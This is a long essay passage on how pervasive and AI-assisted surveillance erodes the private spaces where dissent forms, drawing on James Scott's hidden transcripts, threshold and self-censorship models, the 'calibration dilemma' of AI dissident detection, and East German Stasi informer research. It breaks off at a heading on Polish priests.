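# Pervasive Surveillance and the Loss of Unwatched Places for Dissent

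## Hidden transcripts and the unwatched places they need

Surveillance is the systematic watching of people by those who want to govern, manage or protect them. States watch citizens and employers watch workers, as landlords, slaveholders and churches watched people long before there were machines to help. Phones, cameras, payment records and office software now capture a large part of ordinary life, and AI can sort through more recordings than any human staff would have time to hear. Many objections to this concern privacy, but a separate worry is its effect on dissent. People who cannot safely criticise those in power have tended to do it in private first, and open opposition has often grown out of that private talk. If watchers could reach every place where such talk happens, opposition might fail before it became public.

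The best-known account of that private talk comes from James C. Scott (1936–2024), a Yale political scientist and anthropologist who spent his career studying peasants, slaves and other people with little formal power. His *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) predates the web, and the watchers in it are overseers, gamekeepers, informers and priests. But Scott described the conditions private dissent needs, which are also the conditions a ruler would have to remove to prevent it.

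### Public and hidden transcripts

The idea came out of Scott's fieldwork in a Malaysian village. When he spoke to villagers in private, the poor gave him one version of a local event and the rich gave him another. When the poor spoke in front of the rich, they gave a third. In *Dans le dos du pouvoir* (2008), an interview with Vacarme, he recalled that he began arranging who would be in the room so that he could compare the stories.

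He later named the two kinds of speech. The public transcript is what subordinates and the powerful say and do in each other's presence. The hidden transcript is what either group says and does out of the other's sight, and it often contradicts the public one. For subordinates, Scott describes it as "discourse that takes place 'offstage,' beyond direct observation by powerholders". The word "transcript" is slightly misleading, because Scott also included posture, tone of voice, and conduct such as pilfering or deliberately slow work. An offstage space is any setting, physical or online, where subordinates can talk unobserved by the people with power over them.

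Enslaved congregations in the American South before the Civil War had both a public and a hidden transcript. At services run by the owner or his chosen preacher, the sermons dwelt on meekness and obedience, and the enslaved worshippers controlled their faces and voices. At night some of the same people met without permission to practice nominally the same religion where the owner could not hear them. They gathered in woodland clearings and ravines they called hush-arbors, or stayed indoors and hung up quilts and rags to deaden the sound. There, Scott recounts, they prayed and sang about Moses, the captivity in Egypt and deliverance from it.

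With quilts and a lookout, people could make an offstage space a short walk from the owner's house, without having to find a spot that the owners had overlooked. They took a serious risk to do it.

A visitor who attended only the Sunday service might have concluded that the congregation accepted its lot. Scott thought that historians and social scientists constantly made this mistake. He told Vacarme that public compliance is no evidence of consent, and that one may infer consent only if the hidden transcript contains the same signs of it. (Economists have a related term, preference falsification, for when people under pressure publicly express views they do not privately hold.) If heavy surveillance leaves people nowhere to speak freely, outsiders lose the evidence that would distinguish a contented population from a frightened one. The rulers lose it too, unless their surveillance picks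 up what people would have said in private.

Scott's interviewers asked whether he risked inventing resistance where there was mostly collaboration. He answered with a Black sharecropper from an oral history of the South, who bowed and scraped to get a loan from his white landlord and then went home delighted at having fooled him. Scott conceded that the performance reinforced the racial hierarchy, but it also got the man his loan. He more readily accepted the criticism that he relied too much on binary oppositions and on extreme cases such as slavery, serfdom and caste. He said he started with those cases because the processes are easier to see in them. That is a fair reason for choosing examples, but it leaves open how much of the theory applies to people who can vote, sue or resign. Scott thought that legal rights of expression reduce the need to hide. In a 2017 interview, published as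 *The Journal of Resistance Studies' Interview with James C Scott* (Vinthagen, 2020), he called it less honourable to hide where nobody will imprison or shoot you for your opinion.

### A safe place and trusted company

Scott held that the hidden transcript is least inhibited when people have a secluded place where the dominant are least able to control, watch or repress them, and when everyone present is a close confidant who has been through similar domination.

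Either condition can fail while the other holds. A cellar with an informer in it is out of the master's sight but still dangerous, and two old friends on a tapped telephone may trust each other completely but are still overheard. Both conditions are also matters of degree ("least able to reach"), which fits the places Scott had in mind. People whispered in taverns even though anyone who could buy a drink could come in.

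In the book's chapter on "The Infrapolitics of Subordinate Groups", Scott describes how subordinates also discipline one another offstage. Someone who curries favour with the master by day must face his peers in the evening, and they may shun him or, in a prison, beat him. Factory workers put the same kind of pressure on a colleague who works too fast and so raises the norm for everyone. This pressure can be ugly, but it helps hold a group together against its superiors. It works because subordinates can watch one another's public behaviour, whereas the dominant can rarely monitor offstage talk in full. Surveillance that reached the offstage would therefore expose the talkers and protect informers from their peers.

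Scott called politics in such conditions infrapolitics, meaning low-profile resistance that stops short of open confrontation. The name plays on infrared light, which is outside the visible spectrum, and on infrastructure, because he thought visible politics rests on it. English poaching was one of his main examples. In *Everyday Forms of Resistance* (1989), he wrote that it was almost certainly the most popular crime in England from about 1650 to 1850. Landowners and the Crown were closing off forests where villagers had customarily taken wood, turf and game. The villagers could not win in court and did not try, but they went on taking what they thought was theirs, often at night, and their neighbours kept quiet. In one case the prosecution could find nobody within five miles who would testify against a blacksmith accused of breaking down a dam. People voiced the opinions behind this resistance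 mainly when they had nothing left to lose. Two convicted deer-stealers who were about to hang, for example, said that deer were wild beasts which the poor might lawfully use as well as the rich.

The poachers were safe in large part because they were hard to catch. A forest is large, there were many possible culprits, and a gamekeeper who did meet poachers was likely to be outnumbered. Scott contrasts this with stealing grain from a guarded central granary. The Malaysian farmers he lived among were protected instead by the ruling party's need for rural votes. They under-reported their land and handed over damp or stony rice, delivering less than a fifth of the Islamic tithe that the law required, and this was hardly a secret in the village. The authorities could have collected more by prosecuting thousands of people and hiring more enforcers, but they held back to avoid losing votes. I think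 cheap cameras in the forest would have exposed the poachers fairly quickly, but better surveillance would not by itself have changed the government's decision about the tithe.

### How rulers have tried to abolish offstage spaces

Scott thought the best evidence that such places mattered was the trouble rulers took to get rid of them. Church and civic authorities in early modern Europe regarded alehouses and taverns as places of subversion. Planters in the West Indies and North America went further, preferring to buy people who had no language in common. When a pidgin developed that the planters could not follow, they insisted on a form of English they could understand. They also restricted Sunday and holiday gatherings, especially between plantations, recruited informers, and sent out night patrols with dogs to catch anyone who was out without permission.

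These measures never achieved their aim, and Scott believed they could not have, because the work required enslaved people to communicate. A planter who silenced his workforce would have ruined his harvest. This argument is strong when a ruler can only stop people from talking, but weaker when he can let them talk and record what they say, since recording does not interrupt the work.

Scott allowed for an exception in his discussion of false consciousness, the idea that subordinates absorb their rulers' values and come to see their own subjection as just. He thought this much rarer than other theorists supposed, but granted that it might happen where rulers kept their subjects under close observation and thoroughly atomised them, isolating them from one another so that they could not share grievances or trust those around them. No hidden transcript could form under these conditions, because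 there would be no social setting in which anyone could speak with relative freedom. Scott called this a totalitarian fantasy that no real society remotely approached, though he saw a glimpse of it in a few penal institutions, thought-reform camps and psychiatric wards.

Scott's fullest illustration was the treatment of prisoners of war in Chinese and North Korean camps during the Korean War. Captors exhausted the prisoners, cut them off from the outside, questioned them continually, kept some alone for weeks, and used informers to break up friendships. These methods produced only a modest number of confessions and propaganda statements. Scott used the case to show how far a captor has to go to get even these results. China's surveillance and detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang is the obvious modern candidate for something similar across a whole region.

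Scott's exception requires isolation as well as observation, and people can be watched without being isolated. Asked in Vinthagen's interview why everyday resistance seemed so developed among Palestinians, Scott guessed that decades of daily surveillance and danger had given them practice in working around both, though he warned that he had not thought seriously about the matter. If his guess is right, people who are heavily watched but still have each other may become more skilful at resisting. The exception also concerns belief, which is a stronger result than silence. A ruler who wants only to prevent a strike does not need to convince anybody that the wages are fair, as long as each worker keeps the complaint to himself. We cannot tell from Scott's near-total institutions how much surveillance that takes.

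### Disguised speech

Some dissent needs no hiding place because people voice it in front of the rulers through disguised speech, which conceals what it means or who said it. Scott's examples include rumour, gossip, euphemism, metaphor, folktales and ritual gestures. A folktale in which a small animal outwits a large one can pass as a story for children. An anonymous letter to a gamekeeper is plain in its meaning, but the writer is protected by leaving it unsigned.

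Disguised speech also lets people test how much they can get away with. Scott describes the hidden transcript as pressing on the limit of what is permitted, like water on a dam. If someone makes a slightly disrespectful remark and goes unpunished, others repeat it and go a little further, until remarks that were once risky become normal. Rulers publicly punish the first offender to prevent this. Scott expected such low-profile resistance to survive when rulers closed down open politics, and he described it as a defence in depth for the powerless.

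So disguised speech could in principle outlast the loss of every offstage space, but there are reasons to doubt that it would do so indefinitely. Rulers can punish the disguise. England's eighteenth-century Black Act made it a capital offence merely to be in the woods with a blackened face, on the assumption that anyone so disguised was a poacher. Coded speech also depends on listeners who know the code. Scott says that such speech carries one meaning for them and another for outsiders. People usually learn a code by talking to somebody, so a population that had lost private conversation might go on using old jokes and allusions for years but find it hard to make new ones.

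The linguistic anthropologist Susan Gal made a related criticism in *Language and the Arts of Resistance*. She argued that people can use words and dialects to resist or dominate only through their community's beliefs about language, which Scott's general theory leaves out. Her point matters for any attempt to count disguised dissent from the outside, because the same phrase may be a protest in one town and small talk in the next.

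### Does private talk only let off steam?

Many writers have thought that grumbling behind the master's back helps the master. The sociologist Barrington Moore wrote that even fantasies of liberation and revenge can preserve domination by using up collective energy in harmless talk and ritual. The anthropologists Max Gluckman and Victor Turner said something similar about carnivals and other festivals in which people of low rank briefly mock their superiors. Frederick Douglass, who had been enslaved, called the holidays that slaveholders granted "safety-valves" for explosive feelings, though he meant the pleasure and rest they gave more than any mock rebellion.

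Scott replied that if talk releases pressure, then domination must be producing that pressure, and the people underneath have not accepted their position. This concedes part of his case and leaves in dispute only whether talk satisfies them. Scott judged the psychological evidence inconclusive but mostly unfavourable to the idea that it does. In experiments, people who had been unjustly thwarted stayed angry unless they could hurt the person responsible, and aggressive play or fantasy tended to make real aggression more likely. He also asked why, if festivals drain off rebellion, so many revolts of slaves and peasants had started during them. He said that nobody had compared historical rulers who allowed such outlets with those who did not, and that a proper comparison would have to separate the effect of the mockery from that of the free food and the day off.

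Scott's main argument is that the objection treats talk and action as rivals. The poachers acted on the rights they claimed to the forest, and the shared view that poaching was not theft kept their neighbours from testifying. Because talk and action supported each other, Scott called the hidden transcript a condition of practical resistance rather than a substitute for it.

Scott's argument is persuasive about poaching but less so as a general law. Historians have almost no direct record of what poachers said to each other and must infer it from what they did, as Scott comes close to saying himself. Talk that led to action left traces in court papers, but talk that led to nothing, which may have been most of it, did not. The surviving evidence would therefore favour Scott's argument whether or not it was true.

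The disagreement matters because the two positions predict opposite effects of surveillance. If private talk is a safety valve, a ruler who eliminates it lets anger build towards a revolt. If Scott is right, the same ruler removes what organised opposition needs to grow, and may face little unrest for a long time.

### Three questions about surveillance

Scott's theory runs together several abilities that surveillance might damage separately.

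Whether people can talk unobserved depends on Scott's two conditions, a place out of reach and company they can trust. Surveillance can undermine either one. A microphone lets outsiders listen in, and the suspicion that a friend reports to the police may be enough to destroy trust, even if no friend does.

Disguised dissent may pass in public even if the watchers hear every word. That depends on whether they understand it, can tell who started it, and are willing to punish people for remarks that have an innocent meaning.

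Five friends who trust one another completely may still not know whether people in the next village agree with them. Scott put great weight on the moment when someone first says openly what many have been saying offstage. Such a declaration can mobilise people very quickly, and it regularly surprises rulers because they have mistaken the public transcript for the truth. But people who hear it must still decide whether to act. Scott told Vinthagen that when a strike begins, each worker has to choose whether to stay at the machine or walk out, and that this choice depends heavily on the worker's ties to the people who are already leaving.

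## Models of dissent under observation

Economists and sociologists have built formal models of choices like a worker's decision whether to join a strike as it begins, and some recent models add an authority that watches and punishes. Researchers can use these models to change one factor at a time, such as how much the authority can see, and work out what follows, but they cannot use them to predict how a real population will behave.

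### Why a hated government can look secure

The economist Timur Kuran wanted to know why some revolutions surprise nearly everyone but look inevitable afterwards. Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) opens with examples of this surprise. At the start of 1917 Lenin predicted, in a talk in Switzerland, that people of his age would die before revolution came to Russia. In September 1977, sixteen months before the end of the Iranian monarchy, a CIA study found the shah's position very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, was still telling close associates that the shah would put it down.

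Kuran's explanation is preference falsification. In his model, each person has a private preference between 0, full agreement with the government, and 1, full agreement with the opposition, but publicly takes one side or the other. Supporting a side brings rewards that grow with its size. Misrepresenting one's views is distressing, and more so the further they are from what one says in public. Nobody in the model joins the opposition to change the outcome, since one person among millions makes almost no difference.

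A simple example shows how these motives produce a threshold. Suppose the reward for taking a side equals that side's share of public support, and the reward for honesty equals the closeness between a person's words and private preference. Someone with a private preference of 0.9 will then join the opposition once it has more than 10% of the population, and someone at 0.6 will wait until it has more than 40%. If the government adds a penalty of 0.2 for open opposition, both thresholds rise by ten percentage points, even though neither person's private preference has changed.

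Whether a protest grows depends on how these thresholds are distributed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point in 1978 with an imaginary crowd of 100, but ten people are enough to illustrate it. Suppose their thresholds run from 0 to 9, so that one person will protest alone, another will join once one person is out, another once two are, and so on up to someone who needs to see nine. The first person's protest brings out the second, those two bring out the third, and this continues until all ten are in the street.

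If the person with a threshold of 1 instead needs to see two people protesting, the first protester steps out as before, but everyone else is waiting for at least two, and the protest stops at one person. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. An observer might reasonably conclude that the first group was furious and the second content, even though nine of the ten people have the same thresholds in both groups.

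Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state the general rule that a protest can reach everybody only if, at every size it passes through, more people are willing to be out than are already out. The altered group stops at one protester because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

Kuran's own diagrams show the same thing for a whole country. In one, everybody publicly supports the government unless people come to expect that more than half the population will side with the opposition. When he makes opposition slightly more rewarding, an expected share of just over 20% is enough to win over the entire population. Until those thresholds are reached, public support for the government is unanimous in both cases, so watching public behaviour would not distinguish the safe government from the fragile one. In *Now out of Never* (1991), his later article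 on the East European revolutions of 1989, Kuran argued that people there had misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising by hiding their dislike of their governments.

### What private talk does to a threshold

Scott thought that open opposition grows out of private talk, while Kuran gave private talk a smaller role. Kuran wrote that a person may know what relatives and close friends really think, but that so few people are a poor guide to opinion in the country. He mentions high-level Iranian bureaucrats who criticised the lavish celebrations of the monarchy's 2,500th anniversary only among family and close friends. These conversations were fairly safe, but the bureaucrats could not learn from them how many other people had the same complaints.

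Yet a single safe conversation can restart the stalled protest in the group of ten. If the two people with thresholds of 2 are friends and can talk without fear, they can agree to go out together. Each will then have two companions, the lone protester and the other friend, so neither takes more risk than they were willing to. That puts three people in the street, which satisfies the person with a threshold of 3, and the protest grows to all ten. Kuran's model leaves out such agreements because everyone in it decides separately, based on how much support they expect the opposition to have. But the example shows what surveillance of private talk might prevent. If the two friends are afraid to raise the subject, the protest stays at one person, even though nobody's opinion has changed and the punishment is no harsher.

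Talk can also lower people's thresholds. A neighbour may persuade someone that the government is to blame for his troubles, which changes his private preference. Kuran also counted camaraderie and social support among the rewards of joining a movement, and people who already meet in private can offer each other both. It is harder to correct people's guesses about the size of the opposition through private conversation. Khomeini did it with strikes and demonstrations, which let Iranians see how many others opposed the shah.

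People may also need to know that others have heard the same news. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) includes a model of this for protest under censorship. Authoritarian governments today can seldom stop people from learning about an unpopular policy, so curbing the press mainly makes each person less sure that others know about it. This does not always help the government, because in the model more similar information raises the best attainable chance of a successful protest in some settings and lowers it in others.

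The ten-person example depends on people waiting indefinitely until exactly enough others have joined. Macy and Evtushenko relaxed this assumption by letting simulated people occasionally join too early or drop out too soon, with an average error rate of about 3%. They drew groups of 100 from a population whose average threshold was 25. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the protests reached nearly everybody and the rest failed. With the small errors added, every protest eventually reached the whole group, usually within 25 steps, because sooner or later someone joined too early and raised the count enough for others to follow.

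Random errors help would-be protesters only if the person who steps out early is still there when the others look. Macy and Evtushenko's simulation has no police, but a force that spotted and removed each stray protester within minutes would prevent most protests that start by chance. Random errors also helped much less in groups of ten, whose outcomes stayed unpredictable even after 100 steps, while groups of 1,000 needed only ten steps to bring everyone out. If surveillance breaks a population into small circles that cannot see one another, it also makes such a protest less likely to spread.

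The larger weakness of threshold theory is that nobody can measure the thresholds in advance. Almost any outcome fits the theory, because a protest's failure can be put down to a gap in the thresholds and its success to the lack of one. Kuran's account of why revolutions come as a surprise is convincing, but it also implies that outsiders could not have used it to predict when one would happen. With surveillance, a ruler who could listen to enough private conversations might estimate how many people were ready to turn against the regime, while the people themselves went on guessing. The ruler would learn much less if people realised that someone was listening and changed what they said at home.

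### Deciding whether to speak

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, model how people make that adjustment. They consider one authority, which could be a government, an employer or a social media platform, and many individuals who choose how much dissent to express. Five quantities describe the situation:

- Desired dissent, from 0 to 1, is how much dissent a person would express if nobody punished it.
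- Boldness is how strongly the person cares about acting on that desire compared with avoiding punishment.
- Tolerance, also from 0 to 1, is the level of dissent that the authority lets pass.
- Severity is the size of the punishment for going further.
- Surveillance, from 0 to 1, is how well the authority sees acts that would otherwise escape notice.

The model assumes that strong dissent is easier to see than mild dissent:

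chance that the authority sees an act = surveillance + (1 − surveillance) × dissent expressed

Without surveillance, the authority sees a mild remark at level 0.1 one time in ten and an act at level 1 every time. With full surveillance, it sees both every time. Under what Daymude and colleagues call uniform punishment, the authority punishes every act it sees above its tolerance equally, however far above. It does nothing about acts it misses or tolerates.

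A person with boldness 3 and desired dissent 0.5, facing a severity of 1 and a tolerance of 0.2, can sensibly either stop at 0.2 and be safe or go all the way to 0.5 and risk punishment. Going further is worth 3 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 0.9, so the person will speak freely as long as the expected punishment is below 0.9.

The same comparison gives a cutoff in desired dissent. People who want to express more than the cutoff defy the authority, and people between the tolerance and the cutoff censor themselves:

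cutoff = (boldness × tolerance + surveillance × severity) ÷ (boldness − (1 − surveillance) × severity)

| Surveillance | Expected punishment for acting at 0.5 | Cutoff | What this person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Defies |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.36 | Defies |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.52 | Self-censors |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.53 | Self-censors |

More surveillance silences this person without any change in the law or the sentence, but it does not silence everyone. Somebody equally bold with a desired dissent of 0.6 gains 3 × (0.6 − 0.2), or 1.2, by speaking freely. Such a person defies the authority even when it sees everything, because the punishment is only 1. The authority can then silence them only by raising severity to 1.2 or somehow making them less bold.

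In this model, surveillance affects quiet critics most, because loud ones are easy to see without it. If the authority tolerates nothing and keeps the severity at 1, everyone with a boldness of 3 says what they like when there is no surveillance, because the mildest acts carry the least risk. Under full surveillance, everyone in that group whose desired dissent is one third or less falls silent. They resemble the people who whispered in Scott's taverns, though only loosely, since the model does not distinguish private conversation from other dissent. A remark to a friend is treated as an act that the authority is unlikely to notice without surveillance.

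The pattern changes if punishment grows with the offence, as speeding fines often do. Mild critics may then speak freely even if they are not very bold, because the punishment is unlikely and small enough to be worth risking, while people with stronger views tone down what they say. For example, with boldness and severity both at 1, and tolerance and surveillance both at 0.2, people speak freely up to a level of 0.6, and anyone who wants to go further stops there. Daymude and colleagues use this version to interpret China's "lying flat" meme of 2021, in which people expressed weariness with overwork in places where the stakes were low.

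### An authority that learns

Daymude and colleagues prove that an authority can always find a policy that silences everybody. Under this policy, the authority tolerates no dissent, detects all of it, and threatens a punishment severe enough to deter even the person with the most to gain from speaking. With uniform punishment, a person's gain from speaking is their boldness multiplied by their desired dissent. In a population where nobody's boldness exceeds 3 and nobody's desired dissent exceeds 0.6, a severity of 1.8 is therefore enough. Nobody dissents, so the authority never has to punish anyone. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither the authority nor any individual could do better by changing course alone.

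Under uniform punishment, an authority with no surveillance could silence the same population by raising severity to 3. Perfect surveillance lets it do so with a smaller threat, which may be easier to make people believe. The proof assumes that threats are credible and that individuals act "without collusion", so it does not cover a case where ten thousand people agree to speak on the same morning.

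No real government knows everyone's boldness in advance, so Daymude and colleagues also simulated one that learns by trial and error. It starts with a random policy and in each round slightly changes its tolerance, severity or surveillance. It tries to minimize the combined total of the dissent people express and the punishments it imposes, and returns to the previous setting if that total rises. Surveillance adds nothing to the total.

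In the run that Daymude and colleagues describe most fully, with 100,000 people, the authority starts out tolerating little dissent but lacks the power to enforce that limit. Everyone speaks out, and punishing them all would be too great a burden, so the authority becomes more permissive until it allows everything at about round 250. It then lowers its tolerance in small steps. At each step, the most outspoken people tone down their dissent slightly to stay within the limit, while the authority increases surveillance and the severity of punishment. A bold minority holds out, which leads to a burst of punishments around round 750. By round 5,000 the authority has suppressed nearly all dissent. Daymude and colleagues compare this to Mao's Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, when the Chinese leadership invited criticism and then sent thousands of critics to penal camps and labour exile.

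The outcome depends heavily on boldness. When Daymude and colleagues raised average boldness from 2 to 8, the authority had still not found a way to suppress dissent after 5,000 rounds and continued to tolerate almost everything. Across their wider set of simulations, bolder populations held out disproportionately longer. Stephanie Forrest, one of the three researchers, said in Arizona State University's *When speaking out feels risky* (2025) that a population's willingness to speak out early and suffer for it has an "outsized effect" on how long suppression takes. Harsh punishment is a net loss for the authority while most people are defiant, but once most are quiet, it can punish the rest very harshly without such a loss.

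That is a plausible reading, but the simulations did not test early defiance separately from boldness. Each person's boldness stays fixed, so a population that speaks out early is a bold one and would be bold later too. The time scale is also hard to take literally. Daymude and colleagues treat a round as days to weeks, and 5,000 rounds at one a week would last about 96 years. The simulation includes no elections, wars or deaths in that time.

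Daymude and colleagues also lack data to test the model. The Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self censorship model shows* explains that nobody can tell how much people would have dissented without an authority. The researchers instead offer examples, such as Hong Kong Twitter users who deleted posts and accounts after a new national security law. By their own account, that law lowered tolerance for dissent and raised the severity of punishment, so the example is weak evidence about surveillance.

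### Leaving out the other dissenters

The model's most serious omission for the question of unwatched places is communication. Each individual responds only to the authority. Nobody is safer in a crowd, learns that a neighbour agrees, or arranges to act with anyone else, so the model cannot represent the two friends who restarted the protest of ten. It also leaves out loyal citizens who inform on others. The model therefore shows how surveillance could silence people who are already isolated, but not how much harder it would be to silence them if they still had somewhere to talk unwatched.

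Daymude and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to add social influence by letting people's desires and boldness drift towards the average of those around them. Because very few people in their populations start out both bold and strongly opposed, the averaging nearly always pulled dissidents towards the silent majority. They conclude that this kind of influence cannot explain real, sudden mass movements. But averaging leaves out much of how friends influence each other. People planning a strike, for example, usually want to know who else will come, and they can find this out without anyone's convictions changing.

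*Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025), a study inspired by the Tunisian uprising, treats communication as central to rebellion. Each active rebel in its network influences some number of other people in each period. Rebellion becomes collective if the average is above one, and activity dies out if it is below one. Longer prison terms did not move this tipping point, although they reduced the number of people active once a rebellion was under way. The model also lets the authorities' ability to detect rebels differ from the rebels' ability to reach each other, and repression gains the advantage when detection is stronger.

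Offstage space would help dissenters in such a contest because it lets them recruit without becoming easier to detect. An encrypted chat or a trusted workplace canteen may provide that space, while a public post reaches more people but exposes its author. Severe punishment looks powerful in Daymude's model and weak in the Tunisian one because Daymude's individuals weigh a threat before they act, whereas prison in the Tunisian model temporarily removes people.

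### Picking out the right people

The authority in Daymude's model can miss an act of dissent, but it never mistakes a harmless act for a punishable one. Real systems for spotting opponents do make that mistake, and Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that this limits what AI can do for autocrats. Any system that scores people by risk needs a cutoff above which it raises an alarm. A lower cutoff produces more false positives (harmless people labelled as threats), while a higher one produces more false negatives (real opponents whom the system misses). Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice between these errors "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

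The problem is worst when real opponents are rare. In a city of a million people with 100 organisers, a detector that is right 99% of the time about both organisers and everyone else would find 99 of the organisers. It would also flag 1% of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999. The police would then have a list of about 10,100 names, of which roughly one in a hundred is correct. If they arrested everyone on the list, they would detain 9,999 harmless people, each with relatives and colleagues who know they did nothing.

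A regime could use a higher cutoff. If this cut false alarms to one in a thousand but found only 80 of the 100 organisers, the list would shrink to about 1,080 names, most of them still false alarms, and 20 organisers would remain free. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to swing between the two settings, tightening before sensitive dates and loosening after a backlash, and they call this "threshold whiplash".

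The main example in the research is China's abrupt retreat from its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, soon after protests in which people held up blank sheets of paper. The University of Georgia's *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, a summary of the research, describes monitoring systems that labelled enormous portions of the population as potential risks. This is weaker evidence for the dilemma than it sounds, because the policy confined whole districts in order to stop a virus. The episode shows that restricting huge numbers of people can provoke them, but not that a system for finding dissidents made too many mistakes.

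Anastasopoulos and Lian also make the stronger claim that more data or better engineering will not remove the dilemma. They are right in a narrow sense, because as long as some harmless people look like organisers, any cutoff will produce errors of one kind or the other. But the number of errors can fall a great deal. In the imaginary city, a detector that was right 99.99% of the time about both groups would find practically all the organisers and raise only about 100 false alarms, so the ruler would still have a dilemma, but a far less painful one.

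Follow-up checks can achieve the same result without a better detector. A second test of the 10,098 people on the first list, again right 99% of the time, keeps 98 of the 99 organisers and clears all but about 100 of the harmless people. A third test leaves 97 organisers and one innocent person. This works only if the tests make unrelated mistakes. A program that misreads a sarcastic message will probably misread it again, so the second check would have to use something else, such as travel records or a long reading of the person's other conversations. Human investigators could not do this for 10,000 people very often. AI that reads cheaply might, and it can do so without the suspects ever finding out. False alarms that lead only to another secret check provoke much less backlash than those that lead to arrests.

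Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, assume the opposing view, citing Xu's finding that surveillance makes repression and co-optation more precise and cheaper. Which side is right depends on how well the detectors work. Besides their arithmetic, Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that citizens adapt, for instance by using coded language or moving from public posts to private chats. They also say that local officials have reason to manipulate the numbers. A more accurate program would not remove that incentive, because Beijing would still judge officials by how well they prevent unrest.

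Repression can also degrade the data a detector learns from. A paper whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". The more a government represses people, the more carefully they behave and the less their recorded behaviour reveals about them, so AI trained on those records performs worse. Kuran's theory suggests that the records may not even contain a sign of who will start the next protest, because that person may not know it yet.

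Both arguments concern what the ruler can learn, not what the population can do. If people become so careful that no detector can identify the discontented, the ruler is ignorant, as the shah was, but the people are no longer talking to each other either. Dissidents who escape notice by moving from public posts to small private chats lose most of their audience. Poor detection helps opponents only when it lets them organise unnoticed.

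Inaccurate surveillance can also keep people quiet. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which a regime benefits because citizens believe that its AI sees everything. Daymude's model gives the same result, since people in it act on their own estimate of surveillance. The person with desired dissent of 0.5 in the earlier example stays quiet if he believes surveillance is 0.9, even if it is really 0.2. Anastasopoulos and Lian recommend telling people about the systems' weaknesses, which would help in that case, but would help less as the systems improved and people's belief in them became more accurate.

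Even with a correct list of names, a regime needs people to act on it. In a later article for the Journal of Democracy, *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (October 2026), Lian argues that autocrats still depend on enforcers who can shirk, disobey or defect. In Petrograd in February 1917, the crowds were in plain view, but the regiments that were supposed to control them collapsed when they met them. According to Kuran, nobody had foreseen it, including Lenin.

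## Comparing more and less watched places in East Germany, Poland and China

The simulated authority in Daymude's model can raise surveillance while everything else stays the same. Nobody can do this in a real country, but governments have watched some towns and counties much more closely than others, and researchers have compared what happened there.

Police tend to watch the places that worry them. If a county with many informers also has many strikes, the informers may have angered the workers, or the police may have recruited informers because of the strikes. Researchers therefore look for differences in surveillance that had little to do with how rebellious a place already was, using old district borders in East Germany, the postings of Catholic priests in Poland, and the timetable of a police computer project in China.

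These comparisons also depend on what people recorded. Trade unions recorded strikes, human rights groups list political prisoners, and survey interviewers ask people whether they trust strangers, but nobody counted how often friends criticised the government over dinner. The research therefore measures protest, arrests and trust, and provides at best indirect evidence about private talk.

### Informers in East Germany

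The East German Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, began work in 1950 and grew quickly after a national uprising in June 1953. In the 1980s it had about 85,000 regular employees and 142,000 unofficial informers. The informers, close to 1% of the population, kept their ordinary jobs and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. The Stasi chose its informers and generally turned volunteers away. People could lose a university place or a promotion because of a bad report, and relatives of critics often got into trouble too.

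Under such a network, people still have private places to talk, but they cannot be sure they can trust everyone there. If 1% of everyone's acquaintances were informers, a person with thirty friends and colleagues would have roughly a one-in-four chance of knowing at least one. Most people knew the network existed but could not tell who belonged to it.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied how surveillance in East Germany affected people in the long run. The 2019 working-paper version explains why some places had so many more informers than others. East Germany's government ran nearly everything from Berlin, and the country's 15 districts could not make laws. But each Stasi district office decided how to secure its own territory, and some recruited far more heavily than others. Neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district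 border could therefore have similar economies and histories but quite different numbers of informers.

Lichter and colleagues compared such pairs of counties. For each county, they used the share of informers predicted from the average in the rest of its district, which leaves out informers whom the Stasi recruited for reasons peculiar to that county. They also checked records from the 1920s and 1930s and found no reliable differences between the more and less heavily watched counties in these pairs in religion, voter turnout, extremist voting or unemployment.

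In the average county, 0.38% of the population were informers who actively spied. Counties typically differed from that average by 0.14 percentage points (one standard deviation), so a county one standard deviation above the average had a little over a third more informers. The data on trust come from a household survey that began interviewing East Germans in June 1990. Lichter and colleagues classed people by the county they had lived in before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they later moved.

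A one-standard-deviation increase in spying lowered trust in strangers by 0.098 standard deviations. This small shift would move someone from the middle of the trust ranking to about the 46th percentile. Interest in politics fell by 0.26 standard deviations and political engagement by 0.18. The share of people who intended to vote fell by 4.5 percentage points. People from the more heavily watched counties also earned about 84 euros less a month.

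Scott's hidden transcript depends on trust between close friends, which the survey did not measure. Trust in strangers matters more for whether people from different circles can find one another and act together. Lichter and colleagues quote more direct evidence on small circles from the historian Popplewell, who wrote that the knowledge of being watched prevented independent discussion "in all but the smallest groups". If he was right, East Germans could still grumble to a spouse or an old friend, but found it hard to do so in larger groups.

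The trust result is harder to interpret because the survey measured trust in 2003 and 2008, and East Germans had been able to read their own Stasi files since 1992. Districts with more informers also had more file requests per head. Some of the distrust may therefore come from what people discovered after the regime fell rather than what they suspected while it lasted.

The number of informers is also a proxy for everything else a district office did, since a zealous Stasi chief may have tapped more telephones and arrested more people as well as recruiting more informers. Lichter and colleagues left out East Berlin, so they had only 14 districts, and a few unusual offices could account for much of the variation, although the results held up when they recalculated the uncertainty in several ways. This evidence does not show whether informers reduced protest, but they did not save the government,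 which fell after mass demonstrations in 1989.

### Priests who spied in Poland

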